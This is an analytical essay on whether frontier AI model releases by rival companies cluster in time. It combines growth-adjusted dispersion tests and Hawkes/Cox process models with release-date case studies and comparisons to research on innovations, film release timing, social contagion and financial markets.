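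### A test that allows for growth

Epoch's list lets us test for clustering without mistaking growth for triggering. The simplest test compares each month's count with the monthly mean for that year, so that growth from one year to the next can't inflate the result. Each month's score is the squared difference between the two, divided by the mean. The last column gives the total for each year.

| Year | Launches in each month | Monthly mean | Sum |
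|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.83 | 6.8 |
| 2024 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 2, 1, 3, 1, 1, 4 | 1.92 | 5.7 |
| 2025 | 2, 3, 2, 5, 3, 4, 1, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2.75 | 4.5 |
| 2026, January to July | 0, 5, 3, 5, 3, 2, 5 | 3.29 | 6.5 |

Dividing the total of 23.5 by 39 degrees of freedom (43 months minus four estimated means) gives a growth-adjusted dispersion ratio of 0.60. If launches were independent and occurred at a steady rate within each year, the ratio would fall between about 0.6 and 1.5 in 95% of records. The actual launches are therefore spread about as evenly as that range allows, or slightly more evenly. The invented industry with a branching ratio of 0.4 would have an average dispersion ratio of about 1.9.

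Without the adjustment, the ratio over all 43 months is 0.98, almost exactly the Poisson value of 1. This match is a coincidence, because growth adds variation to the monthly counts and something else removes about as much. Most likely, each company tends to space out its own launches.

The regular spacing of each company's own launches could hide some reaction to other companies' launches, and monthly counts can't detect a company moving a launch by a few days within the same month. A second test avoids both problems by counting only pairs of launches by different companies within a day of each other. Two random dates in a year have about a 3/365 chance of being that close. In 2025, the 33 launches formed 396 pairs from different companies, so chance would produce about 3.3 close pairs. The same calculation for each year, through August 13, 2026, gives a total of 8.7 expected close pairs,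 compared with the 12 that occurred.

Chance alone would produce 12 or more pairs about one time in six. If companies launch only on weekdays, the expected number rises to 10.6 and the excess nearly disappears. But the record is too short to rule out a moderate effect, because 12 pairs are also compatible with a true average as high as 21.

Adding September 2026 has little effect on the first test but a large effect on the second. The five companies made at least seven launches between September 1 and 22. If the list of three launches for August is complete, including both months raises the growth-adjusted dispersion ratio only to 0.64. But the number of close pairs rises from 12 to 20, while chance would produce about 10 on average, or 12 if launches happen only on weekdays. Even with weekday-only launches, chance would produce 20 or more only about 2 percent of the time.

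This is the best evidence of clustering in these dates, but there are two reasons to discount it. Extending the list to include September, which attracted attention because it was busy, makes an excess more likely. Also, five of the eight additional pairs come from four launches in the first week. A complete list through the end of 2026 would give a fairer test. Even a clear excess wouldn't establish imitation, because rivals returning from vacation at the same time could also launch on neighboring days.

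An analyst could reasonably use a smoother growth curve instead of four annual steps, or choose a different set of companies. Some of the dates are also debatable. For example, Epoch lists a model named "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" under January 25, 2024.

### An older dispute about innovations

Economists had a similar argument about radical innovations, the kind that can open up whole new industries. One theory of long economic cycles held that these innovations arrive in clusters about fifty years apart. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, points out that Joseph Schumpeter, the economist usually credited with this idea, instead thought that one radical innovation could set off a swarm of imitators and improvements. Later researchers tested whether unrelated radical innovations also cluster, which doesn't follow from Schumpeter's claim. AI releases raise the same difficulty, since a burst of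 point releases following one important model is different from a burst of independent flagships.

The innovation lists also had problems. Gerhard Mensch, whose 1975 book started much of the debate, relied on a compilation that concentrated on inventions and was not meant to be a representative sample. Alfred Kleinknecht combined several lists and counted an innovation more than once if it appeared in more than one of them. Experts often disagreed about the dates of innovations.

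Many researchers also overlooked the Poisson process, the natural model for events that don't cluster. Kleinknecht and Solomou used tests that assume a normal distribution, and they compared periods whose boundaries came from long-wave theory. Silverberg notes that this can select periods that were busy or quiet by chance. Silverberg and Lehnert had earlier found that the rate of innovation grew by between 0.5% and 1% a year. Allowing for this growth removed much of the apparent clustering, but not all.

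Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, then counted each innovation once, at its earliest date, and fitted models with a curved growth trend. A model whose rate also varied randomly fitted better than a pure Poisson model, so some clustering was real. But they found no regular cycle, and no sign that a burst of innovations led to further innovations. They concluded that those who attributed long waves to clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far."

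The argument continued with *Cycles in basic innovations* (De Groot and Franses, 2005), which fitted a different Poisson model to annual counts from 1764 to 1976 and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. Five overlapping cycles can fit many bumps in 213 annual counts, so this seems weaker evidence for a real rhythm than it first appears. None of the cycles is especially close to fifty years either.

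The lack of knock-on effects is the finding most relevant to a Hawkes process, and the same check can be run on AI launches. If launches trigger more launches over the following weeks, a month that is busy for its year should tend to be followed by another. In Epoch's list, the correlation between neighboring months is −0.26 after adjusting for each year's average, so busy months tended to be followed by quieter ones. But chance could easily produce that figure. The invented industry with a branching ratio of 0.4 would have a correlation of only about 0.17, and reliably distinguishing that from zero would take several hundred months of launches.

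## Imitation: how a rival's launch can change a release date

Rivals seem to affect each other's release dates, but in the best-documented cases the effect is small. After Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI reportedly brought GPT-5.2 forward by less than three weeks. In other well-known cases, both companies had their models nearly ready before either launched, and the only reported change in timing was 15 minutes.

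### Imitation as a counterfactual

Suppose developer A launches a model and developer B launches one soon afterward. B's launch counts as imitation only if its date would have been different without A's. Let *D*₁ be the date B launches, and *D*₀ the date it would have chosen if A had not launched. The effect of A's launch is *D*₀ − *D*₁. If this is positive, B moved a planned release earlier (pull-forward). If it is negative, B waited. If B would never have launched without A's launch, there is no *D*₀, and A's launch has added a release.

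Imitation can happen even when launches are not close together. If B responds to A's launch by releasing 35 days after it instead of 60, the effect is large, but a test that looks for launches within a day of each other would miss it.

Nobody can observe *D*₀ directly. The best substitute is a plan that B made before it knew about A's launch, but AI developers rarely publish these. Executives sometimes say when they would have launched otherwise. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line." Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Pichai meant a few months after ChatGPT's release, that release may hardly have changed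 Google's date.

### Four responses to a rival

Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, sorted the many theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, firms follow others that they believe know more than they do. In rivalry-based theories, firms copy competitors to keep up with them or to limit the rivalry between them. These theories cover all kinds of copying, including products and investments. For release dates, it helps to separate four responses:

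| Response | Reason | Likely effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Keep customers who might switch | Earlier, soon after the rival's launch |
| Learning | The rival's model reveals what is possible or popular | A changed or additional model, usually months later |
| Pre-empting | Reach customers or the press first | Earlier, just before the rival's launch |
| Waiting | Avoid a crowded day | Later |

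Learning is based on information, and the other three on rivalry. Pre-empting is especially hard to detect because B responds to a launch it expects, so its response comes before the launch.

Learning is the slowest of the four. When Google released Gemini 3, its researchers said they had improved pretraining. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that this surprised some people in the field, who thought companies had largely exhausted the gains from that stage, and that there was speculation it had caught OpenAI off guard. A developer that learned from this would change its next training run, and the resulting model would reach the public long after Gemini 3.

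Asaba and Lieberman (1999), in *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, tried to distinguish copying for information from copying out of rivalry in the Japanese soft-drink industry, which introduced about 980 new products a year. The fashion for honey drinks was typical. A cooking-oil company with a small drinks business launched the first one in 1985, Suntory followed in 1986, and 28 firms introduced them in 1989. Firms that copy for information should follow larger companies, whose decisions are better evidence of future demand, and firms that copy out of rivalry should follow competitors similar to themselves. Asaba and Lieberman found that firms entering a new category tended to follow larger competitors, while firms adding products to an established category tended to follow competitors with similar resources.

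The same test could work for AI releases. Developers who imitate to learn should respond to whichever company is ahead, while those who imitate to match a rival should respond to whichever company sells to the same customers. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both leaders and direct competitors, so a reaction between them would fit either motive.

### How film studios choose dates

Film studios often have good reason to keep their releases apart. Einav (2002), in *Seasonality and Competition in Time*, found that the average film earns almost 40 percent of its box-office revenue in its first week. Ticket prices hardly vary between films, so a studio can't win back an audience by charging less. In 1992, Columbia Pictures moved *A Few Good Men* to December 11, the date of Twentieth Century Fox's *Hoffa*. Both films starred Jack Nicholson, and Fox moved *Hoffa* to December 25. This is a clear case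 of waiting, with a known *D*₀ and a shift of two weeks.

Einav's data cover 1,956 films with wide American releases from 1985 to 1999. For 1,897 of them, Einav also collected studios' advance release dates from a monthly trade publication. More than 60 percent of the films changed date at least once, and three-quarters of the changes were by a month or less. Studios moved films earlier about as often as later. Production problems would mostly delay releases, so Einav concluded that most changes were strategic.

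Studios also try to pre-empt each other. They announced a specific release date almost five months ahead on average, and about six months ahead for the biggest films. Einav interprets an early announcement as an attempt to scare other studios away from the date.

Even so, the biggest films bunch around holidays. To find out whether demand justified this, Einav had to separate popular weeks from popular films, because studios save their strongest films for the holidays. Each film plays for several weeks, so films that opened on different dates compete in the same week. Comparing them gives a measure of each film's appeal, and the remaining seasonal variation reflects how much people want to go to the movies at that time of year. About half of the seasonal variation in sales came from the films themselves.

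Einav then modeled the choice of dates as a game in which studios commit to dates one after another, each with some private information. The model fit the studios' choices best when it assumed that they used total ticket sales as a guide to demand. That habit could sustain itself, because strong films produce high holiday sales, and studios then take those sales as a reason to keep releasing strong films on holidays. In a later journal article, *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, Einav (2010) concluded that releases were too clustered around big holiday weekends, and that moving some of them by a week or two would raise revenue. ZEW, a German research center, describes a consistent result in *Strategic Change of a Movie’s Release Date Drives up Sales*. Studios are more likely to move a film when other strong films are due in the same week, and moving it then tends to increase its American sales,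 by up to $6 million.

Films can therefore cluster even though each studio would rather have the weekend to itself. AI companies probably have less reason to avoid each other. A customer can switch to a new model weeks after its launch, and a company can cut its prices, so the main drawback of launching on the same day is less press attention. A company might even choose a rival's launch day to take some of that attention.

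The film industry provides much better evidence, because studios publish their planned release dates and researchers can see when they change. Altman teased GPT-5.2 one day before its release by posting a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic. "Garlic" was reportedly the model's internal code name.

### Why a quick response usually involves a finished model

A frontier model released within days of a rival's launch must have been nearly finished already, because a company can't build one from scratch that quickly. Kahn reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters the company had been building GPT-5.2 "for many months" and that "we don't turn around these models in just a week." OpenAI also spent multiple weeks testing GPT-5.6 for weaknesses and strengthening it against attacks before its limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6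 Sol* (2026). After a rival's launch, a company can usually change only its model's release date, price or presentation.

This puts a limit on pull-forward. If A launches on day *A* and B's model is ready on day *R*, B cannot respond before the later of the two, so

$$D_0 - D_1 \le D_0 - \max(A, R).$$

Suppose B has a model that will be ready on day 20 and plans to launch it on day 45. If A launches on day 10, B can bring its launch forward by at most 25 days. If A launches on day 30, B can gain at most 15 days. Suppose instead that B's model will not be ready until day 150, with a launch planned for day 160. B can gain only 10 days, and its response to a launch by A on day 10 will come at least 140 days later.

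B can bring the ready date forward somewhat by moving staff and computing power onto the project, and it could also shorten its tests. Training is hard to compress, so the pressure from a rival's launch is likely to fall on the last few weeks before release, when much of the safety testing happens. Reporting on the cases below doesn't mention any shortened tests, and Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that it has followed its safety protocols.

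The most direct statement about moving releases earlier in response to a rival comes from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. In January 2025, a week after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, he called R1 impressive and wrote "we will pull up some releases," as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. Altman's position makes this good evidence of intent, but his post did not name the releases or their original dates, so we can't use it to measure the effect.

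Besides shifting release dates, rivalry may add releases by leading companies to set bigger budgets and more ambitious plans. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the AI boom might have arrived later without competition between the two companies. That is plausible, but it depends on many decisions over several years and can't be tested with a list of release dates.

### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

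GPT-5.2 is the best-documented case of a company reportedly changing a release date because of a rival.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 31 | Knowledge cutoff of GPT-5.2 |
| November 12 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| November 18 | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| December 1 | Altman declares a "code red" |
| December 9 | Reported target date for GPT-5.2 |
| December 11 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |

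In the code red memo, Altman told staff that OpenAI would delay other projects, including its advertising plans, to focus on ChatGPT. According to Goldman, the memo also said that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. Later that week, Warren reported in The Verge article *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 ‘code red’ response to Google is coming next week* that OpenAI had originally planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it forward because of pressure from competitors. If so, the original date was December 31 at the latest, and OpenAI moved the launch forward by at most 20 days.

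At the launch, however, Simo said the model was not a direct response to Gemini 3. Simo said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular."

The evidence supports Simo about the model itself. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, listed a knowledge cutoff of August 31, meaning the model's training data covers events up to that date. That is 11 weeks before Gemini 3, and OpenAI's previous two models had a cutoff in September 2024, so OpenAI had probably begun updating the data well before Google's launch. Early customers had also tested GPT-5.2 for several weeks, which, as Kahn points out, means OpenAI had completed the model before the code red.

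The two accounts of the date are harder to reconcile, but they conflict less than they first appear to. Altman was already promising the model for the following week when he declared the code red, so the code red may not have set the date. Pressure from Gemini 3 could still have set it during the previous two weeks. Warren relied on unnamed sources, but they predicted the launch to within two days. Simo had an obvious reason to deny that OpenAI was rushing. Other outlets repeated the story without adding much confirmation. Hall credits Warren in *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*, and TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* gives essentially the same details.

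OpenAI probably brought the release date forward. That would be matching, and the worry behind it was about users. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman said that Gemini 3 had had "less of an impact on our metrics than we feared," Reuters reported.

### A shared launch time on February 5, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other on February 5, 2026 (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). ForkLog's *OpenAI Counters Anthropic with the Release of GPT-5.3 Codex* reported that both companies had chosen the same date and time, and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. ForkLog did not name a source or give Anthropic's reason for the change.

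If the report is right, neither launch can simply have triggered the other, because both companies had chosen a launch time before either model was out. Preparation also took far longer than the gap between the launches. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a period of alpha testing and says recent improvements built on research projects lasting months or years.

The releases may have shared a time because one company learned of the other's plan and matched it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* describes OpenAI's announcement as timed to coincide with Anthropic's, but doesn't establish which company knew what. Both companies were also due to air Super Bowl advertisements that Sunday, which gave each a reason to want attention that week.

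The timing could also be a coincidence. If each company made 12 launches a year, scattered at random over about 250 working days, they would share a launch day about once every 21 months. Launching at exactly the same time is less likely, unless both companies tend to launch at the same time of day.

If Anthropic made the 15-minute change because of OpenAI, the change looks like pre-empting. The order of launches can also be misleading. Opus 4.6 came out first, so ForkLog described OpenAI as countering Anthropic, but Anthropic is the only company that reportedly changed its plan.

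### GPT-5.5 in April 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic launched its latest model. A group of Nvidia employees had already tested GPT-5.5 for several weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, so a working version existed before Anthropic's launch. Axios did not report that OpenAI changed the release date.

A one-week gap is weak evidence of imitation by itself. If Anthropic made 12 launches a year at random times, about one in five OpenAI launches would come within a week after one of them. One possible sign of haste is that OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT and Codex users before finishing the cybersecurity safeguards for its API, the service that lets other companies build the model into their own software. But OpenAI had also launched GPT-5.3-Codex before opening API access to it, so this may be its usual practice.

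Rivalry probably influenced OpenAI's broader plans. Its executives had called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call," and the company shifted its strategy toward business customers. This matching affected what OpenAI built and whom it sold to, but there is no evidence that it determined the week of the launch.

### The cheaper models of September 22, 2026

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, priced 20 percent below Opus 5. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at about half the price of their predecessors. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) reports a gap of minutes between the launches, while *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna* (Willison, 2026) reports about an hour.

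Either way, OpenAI could not have built the models in response to Opus 5.5. It trained them with much the same methods as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September 3, and then tuned them for cost. Nolan also noted that OpenAI often follows a flagship with cheaper versions, so a release like this was likely that autumn anyway.

A company can change a price much faster than a model, so the prices are a better place to look for a same-day response. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Willison's comparison gives these prices per million tokens:

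| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the older OpenAI model | $4 | $20 |
| Grok 4.7, released by xAI on September 21 | $2 | $6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |

Anthropic's new price was the same as what OpenAI already charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Anthropic may have been matching it. OpenAI's new price may have been a response to Opus 5.5, but it also matched Grok 4.7's input price from the day before. Perhaps neither company was responding to anyone that week. Both attributed the cuts to greater efficiency, which would lower prices even without a rival's launch, although competition makes a company more likely to pass the savings on.

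The evidence that Anthropic was responding to Astra is stronger. On September 19, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources who said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum since Astra's launch. IT之家's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对OpenAI竞争压力* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Reuters report, adds data from the expense-management company Ramp, which show Astra with about 13 percent of businesses' AI spending and Anthropic's Claude Fable with about 8 percent. One source said Anthropic was still evaluating the new model's safety while it discussed whether to release it. The company declined to comment.

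Opus 5.5 came out three days later. It may have been the model the sources meant, though they might have been describing a later flagship. If they meant Opus 5.5, its release is consistent with matching, and the response came 19 days after the launch that prompted it. OpenAI's launch on the same day as Opus 5.5, which attracted the comparison, would then have had little to do with Anthropic's timing. Anthropic may have brought the date forward, but no earlier plan is public, and its upcoming stock-market listing gave it another reason to release something soon.

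### Waiting is harder to see

None of these cases involves a company waiting to avoid a rival. That may be because commentators notice launches that fall close together, whereas a week's delay to avoid a crowded day looks like an ordinary gap. Warren reported that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity, or rivals' announcements and leaks, but did not say how often rivals cause a delay. If companies regularly avoid each other, that could help explain the slight evenness of the monthly launch counts, along with each company's spacing of its own launches.

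## Common causes, and why dates alone cannot rule them out

Release dates alone can't show whether companies are reacting to each other or to the same outside events. A process driven entirely by outside events can produce counts with the same average and clustering as a Hawkes process. Financial researchers have argued about this for more than a decade, with millions of events to study, whereas AI developers made only 84 releases in 2025. Records of what companies planned before a rival's launch would probably help more than a longer list of dates.

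### Outside events that can bunch launches

New chips can make larger models practical for several companies at about the same time. Nvidia announced its Blackwell generation in March 2024, and most of the large American developers became customers. Deliveries take months and training takes months more, so new chips would raise the release rate over several quarters but would not explain two launches on one day. The effect on Google would be smaller, because it trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself.

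Research advances are harder to classify. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before answering. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a similar mode, on February 24. All three companies may already have been developing the same published ideas, which would be a common cause, or o1-preview may have convinced the other two that the method worked, which would be a form of imitation. Both probably happened, and the dates fit either explanation.

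Companies can launch models in the same week because their developer conferences fall close together. Google presented new versions of Gemini 2.5 at its conference on May 20, 2025, and Anthropic launched Claude 4 at its conference on May 22. Companies set these dates months ahead, so the two-day gap is weak evidence that one launch was a reaction to the other. One company could still have chosen its conference week with the other in mind.

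Holidays push launches out of some weeks and into others. Lunar New Year fell on January 29, 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on the holiday itself, and Reuters reported that this unusual timing pointed to pressure from DeepSeek. That inference seems reasonable, because a launch on a day companies normally avoid is better evidence of a reaction than a launch on a popular day.

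Fundraising may be another common cause. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week before it announced a $3.5 billion funding round on March 3, 2025, and OpenAI announced a $40 billion round on March 31. When investors are eager, several companies may raise money in the same season, and each may want a new model to show investors. But a strong launch also attracts investors, so these dates don't show whether the funding influenced the launch or the reverse.

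### Government action in June and July 2026

The clearest recent example of a common cause is government action. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both. Both models returned on July 1, 19 days later. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research organization GovAI, also attributes the withdrawal to export controls.

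The government also affected OpenAI. At its request, the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6, according to an October 2026 analysis by the legal publication Lawfare, which called the government's role a de facto licensing system. General access followed on July 9, the same day Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* said the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it.

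Under a test that counts launches by different companies within a day of each other, July 9 would be possible evidence of imitation. If both companies had been waiting for permission, the date might instead reflect when officials gave it. Platformer did not report that officials had cleared the two models together, so this is only a possibility, but the dates alone cannot rule it out.

Regulation has affected other releases less dramatically. GovAI examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the European Union and 7 percent in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, usually data protection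 law, and nine to other causes such as shortages of computing power. Most of these regional delays would not change a list of each model's first release anywhere, but they show that government rules can affect several companies' plans at once.

### How a varying rate can look like triggering

A Cox process is a Poisson process whose rate varies at random for outside reasons. The events are independent of one another given the path of the rate. Releases would follow a Cox process if chips, conferences and regulators made some periods busier than others but no company reacted to a rival's launch.

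The invented industry has 84 releases a year, a branching ratio of 0.4 and an average reaction delay of 10 days. In a second invented industry, companies ignore each other's launches. Outside conditions switch it at random between busy spells, with 0.341 releases a day, and quiet spells, with 0.119. Both kinds of spell last 33 days on average and are equally likely to end on any given day.

The second industry also makes 84 releases a year on average. Its counts have the same variance as the first industry's in windows of every length, so the dispersion ratio is 1.33 by week, 1.96 by month and 2.70 by year in both. The reason is that the extra variance depends only on how strongly releases at two different times go together. For releases *s* days apart, this covariance is

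$$\text{Hawkes: } \Lambda\,\frac{\alpha(2\beta-\alpha)}{2(\beta-\alpha)}\,e^{-(\beta-\alpha)s}, \qquad \text{Cox: } d^2\, e^{-2ks},$$

where Λ is the average rate of 0.23 a day, *d* is 0.111 (half the difference between the busy and quiet rates) and *k* is 0.03 (the daily rate of switching). With α at 0.04 and β at 0.1, both expressions equal about 0.0123*e*^(−0.06*s*).

Just after a release, the expected rate in both industries is 0.283 a day instead of the usual 0.230, and it returns to normal at the same speed. The release helped raise the rate in the Hawkes industry, but in the Cox industry it is only a sign that a busy spell is probably under way.

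Preventing one release in the Hawkes industry would also prevent an average of 0.67 later releases that it would have set off directly or indirectly, whereas preventing one in the Cox industry would not prevent any others.

The two processes differ in how groups of three or more releases are arranged, so a full statistical fit could separate them with enough data. Sornette (2026) tested how well such fits work in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*. Changes in the baseline and the branching ratio can offset each other and leave the overall rate unchanged, so the rate can't distinguish them. The delays between events are more informative, because triggered events tend to follow their triggers at typical delays, while baseline events don't.

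Sornette simulated bursts in which each event briefly triggered an average of 1.35 others, and bursts in which the baseline rose fivefold. The fitting method, which allowed only these two explanations, detected an average above 1 in 71 percent of the records with such triggering and wrongly reported it in only 0.5 percent of those with a baseline surge. That is encouraging, but the method was given the true rate at which reactions faded. In a related test that allowed only triggering as an explanation, assuming that reactions lasted twice as long as they did raised the false alarm rate from 4 percent to 34 percent.

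The simulated records were also larger than any available for AI. Those with a triggered burst of this size typically contained about 750 events, equal to nine years of releases at the 2025 rate. Each burst was a single episode that lasted eight times the typical reaction delay. In the two-speed industry, outside conditions change about once a month, which is only three times the reaction delay, so their effects should be harder to tell apart from reactions.

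### A model with both outside shocks and reactions

Nobody has to choose between a pure Cox process and a pure Hawkes process. The dynamic contagion process contains both. In the version that Laub and colleagues describe, once any effect of the starting conditions has faded, the intensity is

$$\lambda^*(t) = a + \sum_{t_i<t} Y_i\,e^{-\delta(t-t_i)} + \sum_{s_j<t} X_j\,e^{-\delta(t-s_j)}.$$

Here *a* is a constant baseline, the *tᵢ* are the dates of earlier releases, and the *sⱼ* are the dates of outside shocks, which arrive as a Poisson process. Each release raises the intensity by *Yᵢ* and each shock raises it by *Xⱼ*. Both effects fade at rate δ. The model reduces to the ordinary Hawkes process if every *Xⱼ* is zero and *Yᵢ* is constant, and to a Cox process if every *Yᵢ* is zero.

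Suppose six outside shocks a year each add 0.2 to the daily rate, each release adds 0.02, and δ is 0.1 per day. Each shock then directly produces two releases on average, and the branching ratio is 0.2. If the industry makes 84 releases a year, about 55 come from the constant baseline, 12 come directly from the shocks and 17 are reactions to other releases.

The long-window dispersion ratio in this example is 2.01. The formula that converts a dispersion ratio into a branching ratio assumes a constant baseline, so it would treat the clustering from shocks as reactions. It would give a branching ratio of 0.29, almost 50% above the true value of 0.20.

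*Stationarity of Bivariate Dynamic Contagion Processes* (2014) extends the model to two parties that can trigger each other's events while outside shocks also affect them. It notes that an earlier two-party model had correlated shocks and self-excitation but no cross-excitation. A study of two rival developers would need all three. But including all three in a model does not supply the data to separate them, and each one adds unknowns to estimate from the same few dates.

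### Two arguments from the study of social influence

Social scientists have a similar problem when friends or classmates behave alike. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called one version of it the reflection problem. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, without knowing how mirrors work, can't tell whether the image causes the movements or only reflects them. Applied to launches, the argument runs as follows:

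1. A company's number of launches may depend on its rivals' average number and on conditions that all the companies share.
2. Its rivals respond to those same conditions.
3. If the relationships are linear and individual accidents average out, the group's average is therefore an exact function of the shared conditions.
4. The average then contains no separate information, so the data can't show how much of a company's response is to its rivals and how much is to the conditions.

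In symbols, let *y* be a company's launches in a quarter, *ȳ* the group's average and *s* the shared conditions. If *y* = *a* + *bȳ* + *cs* plus an individual accident, averaging over a large group gives

$$\bar y = \frac{a + cs}{1-b}.$$

The average's response to *s* depends only on *c*/(1 − *b*). Suppose new chips raise every company's launches by one a quarter. The launch counts would be the same whether the chips added one launch directly and nobody imitated (*c* = 1, *b* = 0), or the chips added 0.6 directly and imitation supplied the rest (*c* = 0.6, *b* = 0.4).

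The third step is the weakest when the group is a handful of AI developers. With nine companies, chance events at individual companies don't average out. Because launches happen in sequence, a rival's earlier launch can also provide information that shared conditions don't. Tracking each company separately may not solve the problem.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, argue that it generally doesn't. Their argument concerns friends, and it has these premises:

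1. People with similar hidden traits are more likely to become friends.
2. Those traits also affect how each person behaves over time.
3. One person's past behavior can directly affect another's only if the two are connected.

Suppose Joey and Ian are friends. Joey's past behavior is evidence of Joey's hidden traits, which are in turn evidence of Ian's. Because Ian's traits help predict what Ian does next, Joey's behavior predicts Ian's even if Ian never copies Joey. Including both people's earlier behavior in the analysis doesn't remove the problem, and neither does assuming that the relationships between variables are linear.

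For AI developers, the hidden trait might be unannounced research progress. Companies become close rivals partly because they pursue similar research for similar customers. A launch by one suggests that this research has matured, so it predicts a launch by the other whether or not the other reacts. The comparison is imperfect because an analyst usually decides which companies count as rivals, but choosing companies with similar capabilities creates much the same problem.

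*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes this problem from environmental confounding, in which connected people share surroundings that affect them all. Most of the common causes above are environmental. Shalizi and Thomas give the example of two friends who jump from the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 because it is collapsing. Restraining one friend would not stop the other from jumping, though it might if the other were only copying the first.

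Even if Anthropic's launches predict OpenAI's better than OpenAI's predict Anthropic's, Anthropic may not be influencing OpenAI. Shalizi and Thomas found such asymmetries in a simulated network with no influence at all. They can appear when the apparent leaders differ systematically from the followers in a hidden trait, and that trait affects behavior differently across the network. Similarly, a company that regularly gets new chips a month before its rival could appear to lead it.

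Their result still allows influence to be identified if the analyst can measure the hidden traits that affect behavior, or those that affect who is connected to whom. For AI releases, that means collecting data on these traits as well as release dates.

### The dispute over financial markets

An estimated branching ratio can depend heavily on assumptions about the baseline, as the finance dispute shows. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) studied about 24 million price changes from 1998 to 2010 in a popular contract on the S&P 500, an American stock index. They fitted a Hawkes process with an exponential kernel and a constant baseline to windows of 10 to 30 minutes. The estimated branching ratio was around 0.3 until mid-2000, reached 0.6 by late 2002 and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They linked the rise to automated trading, which lets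 traders react to each other faster.

They also compared two days in 2010 with similar price falls. On April 27, after a downgrade of Greece's debt, the branching ratio showed no unusual change. The ratio reached 0.95 during the "flash crash" of May 6, when automated traders amplified a large order. This is some evidence that the method can distinguish outside news from traders' reactions, at least over minutes.

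In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud fitted two-month periods of the same contract with a long-tailed kernel and instead found a branching ratio near 1 throughout 1998–2011. To explain the reported rise, they simulated markets with a true branching ratio of exactly 1 and reactions that became faster over the years, then analyzed the data as Filimonov and Sornette had. The estimates came out below 1 and rose steadily, because the short windows missed slow reactions in the early years and captured more reactions as they became faster.

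In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied that shifting baselines could produce the values near 1, since trading activity often varied by a factor of two to five within a two-month period. They generated independent events for each day at that day's real average rate, so the true branching ratio was zero, and fitted a Hawkes process to two-month stretches of this simulated data. The estimated branching ratio was close to 1 for most of the 14 years.

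Smaller shifts in the baseline also inflated the estimated branching ratio. Joining two simulated records that both had a true branching ratio of 0.5, but baselines that differed by 40 percent, gave an estimate of 0.9. With a 60 percent difference, the estimate was 1. The usual check of the rescaled gaps between events did not reject the false models.

Those results are a concern for anyone who fits a Hawkes process to AI launches, because the monthly average for the five large American companies rose by 43 percent from 2024 to 2025, about as much as in the simulation. The bias may not be as large, since it depends on the length of the record and the shape of the kernel, but passing the standard check would do little to rule it out.

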